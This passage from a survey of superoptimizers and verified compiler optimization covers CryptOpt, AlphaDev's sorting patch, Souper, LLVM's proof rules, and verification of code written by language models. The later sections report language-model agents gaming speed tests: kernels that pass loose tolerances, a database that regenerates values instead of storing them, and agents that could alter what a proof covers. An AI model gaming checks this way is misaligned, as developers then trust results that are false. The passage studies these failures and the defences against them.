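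After the search, the equivalence checker runs the reference and the candidate assembly code on symbols instead of numbers. If one program adds a to b and doubles the result, the checker records the expression 2 × (a + b). If the other adds b to a and shifts the result left by one place, the checker rewrites its expression into the same form. It accepts the candidate if the expressions match for every pair of outputs.

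This checker is far less capable than a full SMT solver. If two expressions are equal for a reason its rewrite rules don't cover, it rejects the candidate. That is less of a problem for CryptOpt than it would be for STOKE, because CryptOpt's search stays close to the reference program's calculation.

Kuepper and colleagues proved in Coq that any assembly code the checker accepts computes what the original mathematical program specifies. The proof covers the rewrite rules, so it could not have been completed with a false rule like A + 0 = A for floating-point numbers. It still assumes there are no errors in Coq's own proof checker, the description of x86-64 instructions, the tools that turn the checker into a runnable program, or the assembler that turns the accepted text into machine code.

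Even a compiler with a correctness proof depends on a description of the processor's instructions. Dasgupta and colleagues note that CompCert, a C compiler proved correct in Coq, relies on its definition of 32-bit x86 instructions being correct, and that it was unclear whether anyone had tested this definition against a processor.

Even with the extra assurance, CryptOpt found the fastest known implementations of the arithmetic underlying two widely used curves, Curve25519 and Bitcoin's secp256k1, on Intel's 12th- and 13th-generation processors. But the proofs took specialist work, and the method applies only to a narrow class of programs without branches or loops.

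### Proved assembly at Amazon: SLOTHY and s2n-bignum

Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses proofs for cryptographic code that includes loops. Its s2n-bignum library contains assembly routines for arithmetic on large numbers, and AWS-LC, Amazon's general cryptographic library, uses many of them. The developers prove the routines correct in HOL Light, a proof assistant with a very small core. The proofs apply to the final machine-code bytes, so unlike CryptOpt's guarantees, they don't depend on the assembler being correct.

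Hand-optimized assembly is usually hard to read and to prove correct. SLOTHY, a tool by Abdulrahman, Becker, Kannwischer and Klein, lets developers write a clear version first, then uses a constraint solver to reorder the instructions, choose registers, and overlap successive passes of a loop. SLOTHY relies on a model of the processor's timing, but an error in that model can only make the code slower. Developers can then prove in HOL Light that the reordered program matches the clear one, without repeating the whole mathematical argument.

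Amazon reported in 2024 that this combination had increased RSA signing throughput on its Graviton2 processors by 33 to 94%, depending on key size. By 2025, AWS-LC had also adopted mlkem-native, an implementation of the post-quantum encryption standard ML-KEM. Its developers used SLOTHY to optimize assembly code for Arm processors and HOL Light to prove that code correct.

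## Measuring the gain and putting the code into use

An equivalence check compares only results, so it will accept a correct candidate that takes ten times as long as the reference. Developers have to measure speed separately, and a timing is weaker evidence than a proof because it applies to one processor, one compiler version and one set of inputs. Even if the gain is real, the program's maintainers still have to decide whether it justifies the extra code.

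### Estimates that mislead

Most searches rely on an estimate of speed. STOKE adds up instruction latencies as if each instruction started only after the previous one finished, but real processors run independent instructions at the same time. For any four one-cycle additions, STOKE estimates four cycles. That is correct if each addition needs the previous result, but a processor with four adders can finish four independent additions in one cycle. Schkufza and colleagues found that the estimate tracked measured times well overall, with outliers among programs that had unusually high parallelism or uneven memory access times.

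AlphaDev estimated running time from program length, which works well only for branchless code. Mankowitz and colleagues timed correct sorting programs of various lengths and found the correlations below, where 1 means time rises in step with length and a negative number means longer programs tend to be faster.

| Routine | Correlation of length with time |
|---|---|
| Exactly 3 numbers | 1.00 |
| Exactly 5 numbers | 0.98 |
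| Up to 3 numbers | 0.65 |
| Up to 4 numbers | −0.02 |
| Up to 5 numbers | −0.68 |

The routines that handle "up to" some number of values contain branches. Separate code for each list length makes these programs longer, but each call runs only the code for its list length. AlphaDev's shortest programs for these tasks had 36 to 45% fewer instructions than the human versions. When AlphaDev minimized measured time instead, the gain was only 4 to 6%. On a programming-contest problem, its fastest program had 29 instructions, compared with 13 in the human version, but took 12% less time because it replaced multiplications with additions and subtractions.

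When Sasnauskas and colleagues compiled Clang with Souper, the resulting compiler was almost 3 MB (4.4%) smaller than the ordinary one but about 2% slower. Souper had only replaced calculations with constants, which should not slow a program down. Versions of Souper based on earlier LLVM releases had produced speedups, and the researchers could not explain the change.

Replacing a calculation with a simpler one can slow a program down. Duncan, a developer who had written an earlier superoptimizer for LLVM, gives an example in a comment on Regehr's post about Souper's results: replacing x + (y − x) with y. This saves two operations, but the program may have to keep y in a register for longer. If it runs out of registers, it has to store a value in memory and load it again later. Duncan found in benchmarks that this was occasionally a problem. A tool that works on LLVM IR can't predict it reliably,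 because the compiler assigns registers much later.

### Telling a speedup from noise

A program rarely takes exactly the same time on two runs. Other programs interrupt it, the processor changes its clock speed, and data may or may not already be in fast memory. Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, who built PIE, a dataset of slower and faster versions of programs, timed identical programs against each other and measured an average "speedup" of 1.12 times (*Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, 2023).

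Averaging ratios can produce such a result by itself. Suppose a program takes either one second or two, with equal probability, and we time it against an exact copy. The four equally likely ratios are 1, 1, 2 and 0.5, and their average is 1.125. Their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is 1.

A superoptimizer adds another bias by choosing the fastest of many candidates. If 100 candidates are equally fast and the timing error has a standard deviation of 2%, the apparent winner will look about 5% faster than average. Developers therefore need to time the winner again and ignore the measurements used to select it.

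A sound comparison runs the old and new programs in pairs, one right after the other, in random order. If all the old runs came first, a processor that slowed down as it warmed up would make the new program look worse. Each pair gives a ratio of running times, and the ratios from many pairs give a geometric mean and a confidence interval. The same procedure should also compare the old program with a copy of itself, to show how large a difference measurement error alone can produce. All of these tests then have to be repeated on each type of processor that matters, with inputs like those in real use.

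Researchers can also reduce the variation in timing that comes from the machine. Sasnauskas and colleagues turned off the processor's automatic speed boost and ran each benchmark on one core of an otherwise idle computer. Mankowitz and colleagues timed programs on 100 machines and used the fifth percentile, the time below which 5% of measurements fall. Interruptions can only make a run slower, so a low percentile is closer to the program's running time without interruptions. But it also ignores runs that are slow because of the program itself, for example on inputs it handles badly.

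Repeating a measurement doesn't remove every error. Two identical functions can run at different speeds because they are at different addresses in memory, and the difference appears in every run until somebody rebuilds the program.

### AlphaDev's assembly becomes C++

In January 2022, over a year before DeepMind announced AlphaDev, Marco Gelmi submitted AlphaDev's sorting routines to libc++, LLVM's version of the standard C++ library. In *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*, Gelmi (2022) proposed using them to sort integers.

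AlphaDev had produced x86 assembly code, but libc++ provides its sort function as C++ source, which each application compiles for itself. The team therefore worked out what the assembly did and wrote it in C++. In simplified form, the swap move in LLVM's source looks like this, where y is already at most z:

```
r1  = z < x
tmp = r1 ? z : x      the smaller of x and z
z   = r1 ? x : z      the larger of x and z
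r2  = tmp < y
x   = r2 ? x : y      keeps the old x, not tmp
y   = r2 ? y : tmp
```

The expression `r1 ? z : x` means "z if r1 is true, otherwise x". The swap move saves its copy on the fifth line.

People therefore run different code from the code that AlphaDev tested. A compiler may translate each `?` into a conditional move, which AlphaDev's program used, or into a branch. On ARM processors, none of AlphaDev's x86 instructions remain. For five numbers, the team chose a 43-instruction program over the 42-instruction one because the longer program led to more efficient C++.

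The C++ version still only compares and copies numbers, so running it on every ordering would prove it correct, assuming the compiler is correct. The patch's revised tests check that the output is in order and that it contains the same numbers as the input. The faulty program that turned 4, 3, 2, 1 into 2, 2, 3, 4 would pass the first check but fail the second.

### What the benchmarks showed

Mankowitz and colleagues report improvements of up to 70% for sequences of five numbers and about 1.7% for those with more than 250,000. Their detailed results vary by processor and type of number. These are the changes in running time, where a negative number means that the new code was faster:

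| Length of array | Integers, Intel Skylake | Integers, ARMv8 | Integers, AMD Zen 2 | Floating point, Intel Skylake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7.1% | +4.0% | not significant | −7.4% |
| 3 | −55.2% | −51.0% | −60.2% | −60.7% |
| 5 | −70.9% | −61.0% | −69.7% | −71.1% |
| 16 | −9.1% | −4.6% | −2.7% | +2.1% |
| 64 | −5.7% | −3.0% | −0.7% | not significant |
| 1,024 | −2.8% | −2.6% | −0.7% | +0.5% |
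| 262,144 | −1.0% | −1.7% | not significant | +1.2% |

The integers in this table have 32 bits. The gain shrinks for long arrays because the program spends most of its time splitting them into smaller pieces, and the patch did not change that step. On Skylake, the program became slower for floating-point arrays of 16 numbers and for those of 256 or more. The paper's main text mentions only improvements, for all three processors and all the number types.

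The first row is a control, because an array with one number is already sorted and none of the new code runs. The benchmark still shows a 7% gain on Skylake and a 4% loss on ARM. Both differences are statistically significant, meaning that random variation between runs is very unlikely to explain them. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the losses at this length to noise, because the measured times are very small. The gains at this length must then be noise too, although Gelmi's submission lists one-element arrays among its significant improvements.

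On Skylake, the unexplained difference is about 0.3 nanoseconds. If it is a fixed amount per call, it hardly affects long arrays, because those calls take far longer. But it shows that a statistically significant difference isn't necessarily caused by the new code, so gains of 1 or 2% call for caution. The gains of 50 to 70% are much too large to explain this way.

Most of the gain came from removing branches, not from AlphaDev's new instruction sequences. The old library code used branches, and a processor predicts which way each branch will go so that it can start on the next instructions early. When it sorts random numbers, its predictions are often wrong and it has to discard that work. Branchless code avoids this problem, and programmers had known for years how to write it using sorting networks.

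AlphaDev could not shorten the standard network for sorting four numbers, but the new routine still took 64% less time than the old one on Skylake, so the speedup did not come from a shorter network. Kutenin (2022), who worked on sorting at Google, similarly writes in *Changing std::sort at Google's Scale and Beyond* that the 2–3% gains reported for integers came mostly from removing branches, and that saving one instruction is unlikely to show up in a benchmark. The deleted instruction was a copy, which the processor can overlap with other work, so it took almost no time.

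The benchmarks in Gelmi's submission also used random integers, which are the worst case for the old code. When the data is already nearly sorted, branches are easy to predict, so the new code should gain less and could even be slower.

Kutenin describes another change to the same library that reduced branches in the splitting step and saved about 50% when sorting random arrangements of integers. For long arrays, that is far more than the new routines for three to five numbers could save.

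### What the reviewers asked for

Much of the review concerned when the library should use the new code. A reviewer asked why it applied only to integers, and Gelmi extended it to floating-point numbers after running more benchmarks. The reviewer then suggested including other small types, such as `optional<int>`, which holds either an integer or nothing. Gelmi's tests showed almost no change on Skylake, but on ARM the new code was about 14% slower for arrays of four or five elements. The code still gave the right results, but Gelmi thought it was slower because the compiler had not produced conditional moves for this type.

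O'Dwyer, another reviewer, wanted to be sure the new functions didn't make unnecessary copies of the comparator, the function a program can supply to decide which of two items comes first. He also asked for tests at lengths 3, 4 and 5, where the new code runs, and proposed restricting that code to data stored in one continuous block. In February, he suggested delaying the patch until the library had `ranges::sort`, a newer sorting interface, because adding it would change the same code.

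Gelmi declined to include pointers, which programs often sort with a custom comparator, and later limited the patch to simple comparators. Dionne, who maintains libc++, approved the patch on 6 April 2022, calling it a "no-brainer" now that it applied only where the team knew it would help. The library adopted it two days later.

This restriction also avoided a problem Google had when preparing to replace its whole sorting algorithm. Kutenin reports that a couple of thousand tests at Google depended on how the old algorithm ordered equal items, an order that C++ does not guarantee. The team found these tests by shuffling each array before sorting it, which made them likely to fail. Fixing them took about a year. The AlphaDev patch could not cause such failures when sorting plain integers.

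Comparators also caused problems. C++ requires a comparator to be consistent; for example, it must not rank an item before itself. Kutenin found programs that broke this rule. In one, sorting 30 items worked but sorting 31 crashed, because the library used a different method for longer arrays. LLVM later withdrew another sorting optimization from its version 16 release. It was correct for every program that followed the rules, but inconsistent comparators could make it read outside the array.

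### What happened to the sorting code

LLVM's developers have continued to revise the file. In August 2024, they simplified the code that chooses between the branchless and ordinary routines, without intending to change sorting speed. They reversed the change in September because it had made sorting slower. They restored it in October after finding that it slowed down small inputs but fixed an earlier slowdown for large ones, which they considered more important.

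A version of the file from 2025 or later still contains AlphaDev's swap move, once in the routine for three numbers and three times in the routine for five. The routine for four is a sorting network with no contribution from AlphaDev. The library uses these routines only to sort built-in number types in contiguous memory, in plain ascending or descending order. The routine for three numbers now also returns whether it moved anything, which AlphaDev's program did not do.

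If the library fails to recognize a plain comparison, it uses the slower code and still sorts correctly. A reviewer of LLVM's `ranges::sort` worried in June 2022 that its custom comparator would cause the library to use the slower code. No correctness test would detect the slowdown, so the developers discussed looking for it in benchmarks or in the compiled code.

### Souper's suggestions, rewritten by people

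Souper's developers instead mostly gave compiler engineers a list of possible improvements to implement by hand. An engineer at Microsoft extracted 15,846 different fragments from the Windows kernel, each with at most five instructions. Souper found a more efficient form for 935 of them within a minute each. Many of these were rewrites that Microsoft's Visual C++ compiler could already make but had not applied, because other code needed the intermediate results. From the rest, the team chose 40 that occurred often.

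The team rewrote each of the 40 in a general form, verified that form with Alive, and added it to Visual C++. For the shift example, the general rule replaces (x >> k) = 0 with x < 2^k for any shift k smaller than the width of x. Souper's proof covers only k = 3, so the team had to prove the general rule separately with Alive.

Some suggestions revealed facts that the compiler couldn't work out. Souper found that (x OR 5) AND 4 is always 4, because 5 already contains the bit that 4 selects. The team handled this case and many others by writing an analysis that tracks which bits of a value must be 0 or 1, instead of adding a rule for those two constants. A second new analysis finds bits that can't affect the program's result, so the compiler can delete the code that computes them.

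These changes saved a few kilobytes in the Windows kernel, or about 0.1%. A complete 64-bit Windows 10 build shrank by 316 KB, or about 0.02%. Some individual files grew, mainly because the compiler now copied more functions into the places that call them. Sasnauskas and colleagues give no running times for Windows, so the effect on speed might have been larger or smaller than the effect on size.

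They also sent LLVM's developers lists of rewrites that Souper had found in 2014 and 2015. To avoid wasting the developers' time, they ranked the rewrites by how often each appeared in compiled code or ran in a finished program, and removed those that LLVM could already do. Developers implemented some of the suggestions, and one developer listed seven changes that resulted directly or indirectly from Souper.

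LLVM's developers did not want some correct rewrites, even ones that removed an instruction. One of Souper's suggested rewrites replaces the test "(x AND 1) is not 0" with a single instruction that keeps only the lowest bit of x. LLVM does the opposite by design, turning the single instruction into the two-instruction test. Its peephole rules are meant to put each calculation in one standard form, so that later rules need to recognize only that form. A rewrite that saves an instruction but departs from the standard form can prevent other optimizations.

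Another reason to refuse a rewrite is that other code may still need the old values. Suppose a program calculates x + 1 and then multiplies the result by 3. A compiler could replace this with 3x + 3, which also takes two instructions. But if the program uses x + 1 elsewhere, the compiler has to keep the old addition, and the total rises to three instructions.

### Proofs and judgement in LLVM's own rules

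LLVM now also asks human contributors for proofs. Popov (2024) proposed written guidelines for contributions to InstCombine, LLVM's main peephole optimizer, in *[InstCombine] Add contributor guide*. Under the April 2025 version of LLVM's *InstCombine contributor guide*, anyone proposing a new rule should include at least one proof from Alive2.

The proof should be as general as the rule. In the guide's example, a rule replaces "x / C < x" with "x > 0" for signed numbers. A proof for C = 123 succeeds, but the rule is wrong for C = 1, since 5 / 1 is not less than 5. If the contributor makes C a variable, Alive2 finds this case, and the proof succeeds only with the precondition that C is not 1.

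A mistake in the precondition can make a proof useless, and the guide contained such a mistake. Its sample code for "x is a power of two" counts the 1 bits in x, but then tests whether x equals 1 instead of whether the count equals 1. With this precondition, Alive2 would accept a rule that replaces y × x with y for any power of two x, because it would check only the case x = 1. The compiler would then turn y × 8 into y, even though the solver and the proof were correct.

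Alive2 sometimes runs out of time. LLVM advises contributors to try smaller integers first, then to have Alive2 ignore undef, LLVM's unspecified value. The second option can hide errors, but according to LLVM's guide it is usually safe if the rule doesn't use any value more times than before. For example, replacing 2 × y with y + y uses y an extra time and is wrong when y is undef. If nothing works, contributors may submit the unfinished proof anyway, and reviewers can study the rule themselves.

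Alive2 checks the proposed rule, but not the C++ code that a contributor writes to find the pattern and replace it. The contributor might forget to check whether C is 1, for example. The LLVM project therefore asks for tests in which exactly one precondition fails, to confirm that the compiler doesn't apply the rule. It also asks for tests in which other code uses the intermediate values, to confirm that the rule doesn't increase the number of instructions.

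Reviewers may reject a rule as not useful enough even if it has a complete proof and good tests. According to the guide, a rule that real programs don't need has negative value, because it takes up reviewers' time, complicates the compiler and slows down every compilation. Reviewers don't require evidence when a rule is obviously useful, but they may ask for it if the rule is complex or unusual. The guide says they will probably reject rules based on missed optimizations found by fuzzers, which generate random test programs, unless somebody shows that the pattern occurs in real code. The same objection would apply to rules found by running a superoptimizer on random code fragments.

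Reviewers also judge how general a rule should be. A rule for one constant may help one program but miss a nearly identical one, while a very general rule may add code for cases that never occur. A rule that handles "equal" should normally also handle "not equal", but it should support vectors of differing constants only if this adds no complexity. The guide calls the right level of generality "quite subjective" and offers only broad guidelines.

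## Language models as the source of candidates

STOKE's best-known result is 11 instructions long, and Souper combines a few integer operations at a time. A language model can instead rewrite a whole function, replace its algorithm or write a complete database.

A model can also use information about the check. Coding agents, which are language models that can read files, run programs and revise their work, may see the test inputs or the code that generates them. An agent can then write a very fast program that only looks up stored answers to the tests. STOKE's random edits would be unlikely to produce such a program. If developers reward a model for fast programs that pass, the result may therefore be reward hacking, in which the model gets a good score without doing what the developers wanted.

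### GPU kernels and a loose test

A GPU kernel is a function that runs on a graphics processor, often as part of a neural network. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, supplies reference programs written in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks, and asks for faster kernels that do the same job. Its original test runs both programs on five sets of random inputs, always with arrays of the same size. The kernel passes if each of its output numbers c is close to the reference's number r:

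|c − r| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 × |r|

The tolerance allows for rounding, but if every correct answer is between −0.01 and 0.01, a kernel that always returns 0 will pass. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found flaws in about 40 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, including very small outputs and outputs that hardly change with the input.

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models write and repeatedly improve kernels for 200 of these tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but some kernels that exploited flaws in the benchmark appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster. When the researchers removed the flawed tasks, the average fell to 1.49 times.

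They built a stricter benchmark that varies the inputs and starting conditions. They also used language models to screen kernels for compilation errors, memory errors and wrong numbers before testing them on a GPU. On small sets split evenly between good and bad kernels, the screening models were right 82%, 80% and 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models are too unreliable for a final check, but here they are only used to select which kernels to test, like PrediPrune's filter for Souper. Screening raised the share of working kernels from 55–70% to 80–85% on the easier half of the tasks, which compute a network's output. The harder half compute the gradients used in training.

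### What the 39.5% failure rate measures

In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) audited 2,638 model-written kernels from a public training collection. The collection doesn't directly record whether a kernel was correct, so they counted a kernel as accepted if it had a recorded speedup. They compared each kernel with its PyTorch reference on unusual inputs, at different array sizes and over repeated runs.

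Of these kernels, 1,043 (39.5%) failed in a way that no rounding tolerance could excuse. Some failed in more than one way:

| Failure | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Did not reproduce the reference's NaNs and infinities | 868 |
| Gave different results on repeated runs | 126 |
| Did not run | 62 |
| Returned the same block of memory from separate calls | 25 |
| Caused a GPU error during the tests | 16 |

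Most PyTorch operations return NaN, the marker for an invalid result, when one of their inputs is NaN. For example, the maximum of 2, NaN and 5 is NaN in PyTorch. A kernel might start with 2 and replace it whenever it finds a larger number. Testing whether NaN is larger than 2 gives false, so this kernel skips the NaN and returns 5.

Whether that is a bug depends on whether callers may pass NaN to the kernel, since its answer is right for every other input. Nobody had stated a precondition excluding NaN or checked that callers satisfy it, and the kernels were meant to replace the PyTorch code directly. NaN is also often the first sign that a network's training has gone wrong, so a kernel that hides it makes the fault harder to find.

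Without the NaN and infinity test, the failure rate drops from 39.5% to 8.7%. The remaining failures are harder to excuse. For example, one matrix multiplication kernel got its recorded speedup of 4.04 times by reusing its output memory, which meant a second call could overwrite the result of the first.

If tests with a rounding tolerance also count, 62.1% of the kernels failed at least one. KernelBench's standard test accepted 1,487 kernels that the audit rejected, and rejected only 14 that the audit accepted. Shah and Shrestha examined 31 of the disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 to be clearly broken, 8 to depend on the tolerance, and 7 to be out of scope. The 62.1% figure therefore probably overstates the problem somewhat.

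The rate also varies between collections. Shah and Shrestha tested a second set, 213 kernels from the company Sakana AI, and found failures in 20.2%, excluding tests of numerical precision. Most of the failing kernels broke when the array size changed, and only one gave wrong values on ordinary inputs.

### A database that did not store its data

*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel et al., 2026) describes Jitskit, a group of language-model agents that write key-value stores, which are databases that save each value under a key and return it on request. The agents design each store for a particular machine and workload, then revise it using test results and speed measurements.

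After about 12 revisions without progress, one store became about six times faster. The benchmark generated each value from its key and a small seed. The new version of the store kept only 16 bytes per key and reran the generator whenever the benchmark read a value. The recomputed values matched the originals, so every test passed.

The main experiments use a benchmark of 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 GB, and memory limits of at least 8 GB. At 16 bytes each, the values take 4 GB, which fits within even the smallest limit. A human reviewer who was surprised by the speedup found the random-number generator in the code for reading values. Real data doesn't come from that generator, so the store would have lost most of what users saved.

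The researchers fixed this test by adding hidden random data to the values in each run. They list nine such hacks, including these four:

| What the code did | Result | Change to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Kept one bit per key and made up the value on request | About 37 times faster | Check every full value |
| Used each key directly as a position in an array, because the test keys were closely spaced integers | 17% faster | Secretly shuffle the keys in each run |
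| Identified a 64-bit key by a 32-bit hash | 0.06% of operations wrong | Check full values over about a billion operations |
| Overwrote a value while another thread could be reading it | 3 wrong reads in 675 million | Include the key in each value |

Ten reviews of the code had missed the last of these errors.

One of Jitskit's agents, the auditor, periodically reads the new code and writes tests for any shortcuts it finds. Later versions must pass these tests too. STOKE similarly adds the solver's counterexamples to its tests, but a solver can eventually prove that none remain, whereas an auditor that finds no more shortcuts may have missed one.

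Jitskit's stores were faster than the best existing system on all 18 specifications, by up to 4.6 times, but Liu and colleagues found that the stores still had faults that would matter in real use. One store discards a write if it finds no free slot after 64 tries, which "should be extremely rare" according to a comment in its code. Others stop working when their fixed storage fills up, which didn't happen during the 30-second benchmark. None of the stores reclaims space from old data, though one competing system does so continuously, so part of their speed may come from skipping necessary work. The researchers conclude that better tests may not be enough for the hardest failures and some form of verification is probably necessary.

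### Vector code checked by Alive2

Taneja, Laird and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Vectorizer*, used GPT-4 to rewrite C loops with vector instructions that process eight numbers at once. One of their test loops does this on each pass:

```
a[i] = a[i] * c[i];
b[i] = b[i] + a[i+1] * d[i];
```

GCC, Clang and Intel's compiler all left this loop unchanged because it reads a[i+1] before the next iteration changes it. GPT-4's version loads the old values it needs before writing new ones, so the result stays the same. This version ran 2.09 times faster than the code from Intel's compiler and about 8 times faster than GCC's.

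The system tests each rewrite on random arrays and returns any failure to GPT-4, for up to ten attempts. Alive2 then checks the rewrites that pass. The results for 149 programs were:

| Outcome | Programs |
|---|---|
| Failed the tests | 24 |
| Passed the tests, but Alive2 found a difference | 37 |
| Passed the tests, but Alive2 gave no answer | 31 |
| Passed the tests, and Alive2 proved the rewrite correct within its limits | 57 |

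The last row is the 38.2% that Ye and colleagues cite. Alive2 reached no verdict on 31 of the other programs, so those 31 may be correct. Alive2 found that 37 (30%) of the 125 rewrites that passed the tests were wrong.

In one of the 37, the original loop reads an element of array c only when a condition is false. The vector version always loads eight elements of c. If the original never reads some of those elements and they lie beyond the end of the array, the vector version may read memory it isn't allowed to read.

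The 57 proofs also assume that separate arrays don't overlap and that the number of iterations is a multiple of the number the vector code handles at once. A vector loop that handles eight elements at a time and has no code for leftovers can be proved correct under these assumptions but fail on an array of ten elements, because its second pass writes six elements past the end. Before using such code, a developer needs to add a guard or a separate loop for the leftovers.

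### Training on the verdict, and judging by model

LLM-VeriOpt (2026), another system that Ye and colleagues list as using Alive2, also uses verification to guide the model's training. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely. The model could then learn to write code that Alive2 can prove correct, so that fewer checks end without an answer. But if the reward also depends on speed, training will favour any fast, wrong program that Alive2 accepts, such as one that fails only after more loop passes than Alive2 examines.

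T-LLM (2026) combines CBMC, a bounded checker for C programs, with a language model that judges whether a rewrite is correct. Ye and colleagues cite a false-acceptance rate of 33.8%, which normally means the check accepts about a third of wrong programs. If 30 of 100 candidates were wrong and the check accepted all 70 correct ones, it would also accept about 10 wrong ones, so about one in eight accepted programs would be wrong.

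A model's rewrites can pass a sound check and still be poorly optimized. In *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*, Singh, Feng and Saha (2026) trained a model to copy Wyvern, a hand-built optimizer that delays calculating a function's argument until the function needs it. Each rewrite had to pass Alive2's check, and they saw no change in program behaviour. But only 9.8% of the benchmark programs ran at least as fast as Wyvern's versions, and about 76% were slower.

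Models have done better at turning single rewrites into general compiler rules, which Souper can't do. Liao and colleagues start from examples such as this one, where ⊕ is exclusive OR:

((x ⊕ 173) AND 94) ⊕ 57 = (x AND 94) ⊕ 53

It isn't obvious where 53 comes from. The general rule replaces the first three constants with A, B and C:

((x ⊕ A) AND B) ⊕ C = (x AND B) ⊕ D, where D = (A AND B) ⊕ C

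In the example, 173 AND 94 is 12, and 12 ⊕ 57 is 53. The model proposes a more general rule in stages by replacing constants, simplifying the pattern, relaxing the preconditions and extending the rule to other number sizes. Alive2 checks the proposals, and a separate tool estimates whether the new code is faster.

This method generalized 90 of 102 optimizations. It generalized 74 of the 81 that use only integers, while Hydra, an earlier tool built on Souper, generalized 35. The researchers took 62 of the 102 cases from LLVM reports published after the models' training data ended, so the models are unlikely to have memorized those answers. In one case, an LLVM maintainer had written that he didn't know how to generalize the rewrite. The researchers posted the model's rule, and the maintainer agreed that it was correct and general.

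Models can also help with the check. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* presents Trivet, in which a model writes either a proof that an LLVM rewrite is correct or a counterexample. Lean's proof checker then accepts or rejects what the model wrote. This is another way to settle cases where Alive2 times out.

### A faster function with a proof

*The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models in compilers, calls rigorous verification of all code transformations at scale a costly and open problem. Later the same year, Ye and colleagues had an agent write both the faster program and the proof. Given a Lean function f, the agent writes a function g and proves that

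for every x, g(x) = f(x).

The proof covers inputs of any size, so unlike Alive2's check, it has no loop bound. Letting the agent see the timing inputs doesn't weaken the proof. The agent might tune g to run fast on them, but g must still be correct on every input. The researchers withheld these inputs in the experiments anyway because they wanted to measure general improvements.

An agent could still try to cheat by changing what the proof is about. The acceptance procedure therefore copies the agent's work into a fresh copy of the program and enforces several rules:

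| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The old function and its callers must stay exactly the same | Changing the old function to match the new one |
| The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms | Assuming the conclusion, or leaving a gap in the proof |
| The agent may not substitute other compiled code for its function | Proving one function correct and running another |
| The proof may not rely on running compiled code | Making the proof depend on the compiler |
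| The agent may not redefine equality for the types involved | Proving a weaker statement that looks like equality |

Lean's small proof checker then verifies every step of the proof. Users still have to trust that checker, as well as Lean's compiler and runtime to translate the proved function correctly. The procedure applies only to functions whose behaviour Lean fully defines, which excludes code that reads files or uses a network.

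### From exponential recursion to a table

One reference function returns the length of a list's longest increasing subsequence, the longest rising sequence you can get by deleting numbers from the list. For the list 3, 1, 2, 5, 4, it returns 3, the length of both 1, 2, 5 and 1, 2, 4.

The reference goes through the list and tries both keeping and skipping each number, as long as the kept numbers rise. On a rising list of 30 numbers, this creates about a billion branches. The agent's version works backwards and records the longest rising sequence that starts at each position:

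| Number | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest sequence starting here | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The entry for 1 is 3 because the best larger number after it is 2, whose entry is 2. The answer is the largest entry in the table. For 30 numbers, this takes fewer than 500 lookups.

The two programs keep track of different information. The reference remembers the last number it kept, while the table has an entry for each position. To connect them, let H(s, p) be the reference's answer for a remaining list s when the last number it kept was p, or when it has kept none. Let Q(s, p) be the largest entry in the table for s among numbers greater than p, or among all numbers if p is "none". If no number qualifies, Q is 0. The key lemma is

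for every list s and every p, Q(s, p) = H(s, p).

The proof is by induction on the length of the list. For an empty list, both sides are 0. Otherwise, let x be the first number and r the rest of the list, and assume the lemma holds for r. The table's new entry for x is 1 + Q(r, x).

- If p is "none" or less than x, the reference can keep x or skip it, so H(s, p) is the larger of 1 + H(r, x) and H(r, p). The table gives the larger of 1 + Q(r, x) and Q(r, p), which is the same by assumption.
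- Otherwise, both programs must ignore x, leaving H(r, p) and Q(r, p), which are also equal by assumption.

The original question is the case where p is "none", but the lemma has to cover every possible p because, after the reference keeps x, the proof needs the result for the shorter list with p = x.

The new function was about 4,468 times faster on the timing inputs.

### Gains on 189 small functions

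Ye and colleagues tried the method on 189 small functions from Verina, a collection of Lean programming tasks, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent produced faster, proved versions of 156 of them. The geometric mean speedup was 1.85 times and the median was 1.12 times. Both figures include the 33 functions that didn't improve, each counted as a speedup of 1.

A few very large gains raise the mean. The largest, a speedup of about 128,000 times, came from using a formula instead of a loop to sum a series. Of the 156 improvements, only 38 made a function more than twice as fast, and 85 were 25% or less. The researchers timed each pair of functions nine times to reduce noise, but they counted any measured speedup as an improvement, so some of the smallest gains may not be real.

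The reference functions were also easy to speed up because their authors had aimed for correctness over speed. One finds a square root by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the agent replaced it with a library function that was 21 times faster. Another repeatedly appends numbers to a list and looks them up by position, which is slow because each lookup has to go through the list. Switching to an array made it 125 times faster, and the proof only had to show that the array and the list always held the same numbers.

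Another reference program counts every item in a list and then looks for one that makes up more than half of it. The agent's version stops as soon as an item passes that threshold. To prove this correct, the agent had to show that two different items can't both make up more than half of the list.

### Whole applications

Few ordinary applications are written in Lean, so Ye and colleagues used 17 of the programs their agents had ported from C, C++, Go and Rust. An optimizing agent chose functions to improve and produced 92 proved rewrites. All 92 were faster than the Lean functions they replaced, with a geometric mean speedup of 1.86 times.

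One application selects notes by their tags. The translated code removed extra spaces from the requested tags for every note, while the agent's version did so once at the start. This made the function 5.45 times faster than the translated code and twice as fast as the Go original, which had the same inefficiency.

Whole applications improved much less. Of 51 tests of typical uses, 47 became faster, but the geometric mean speedup was only 1.12 times. Speeding up one function doesn't affect the time spent elsewhere. For example, if a function takes 23% of a program's running time and becomes 1.86 times faster, the whole program becomes about 1.12 times faster.

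Even after optimization, the proved Lean applications ran at 0.148 times the speed of the originals by geometric mean, so they took almost seven times as long. Only 3 of the 51 tests ran faster in Lean than in the original language.

The switch could also change what the program does, because the proofs don't cover the translation. Overall, the translated code passed only 87.7% of the tests that the original programs passed. For the file compressor 7-Zip, it passed 62.7%.

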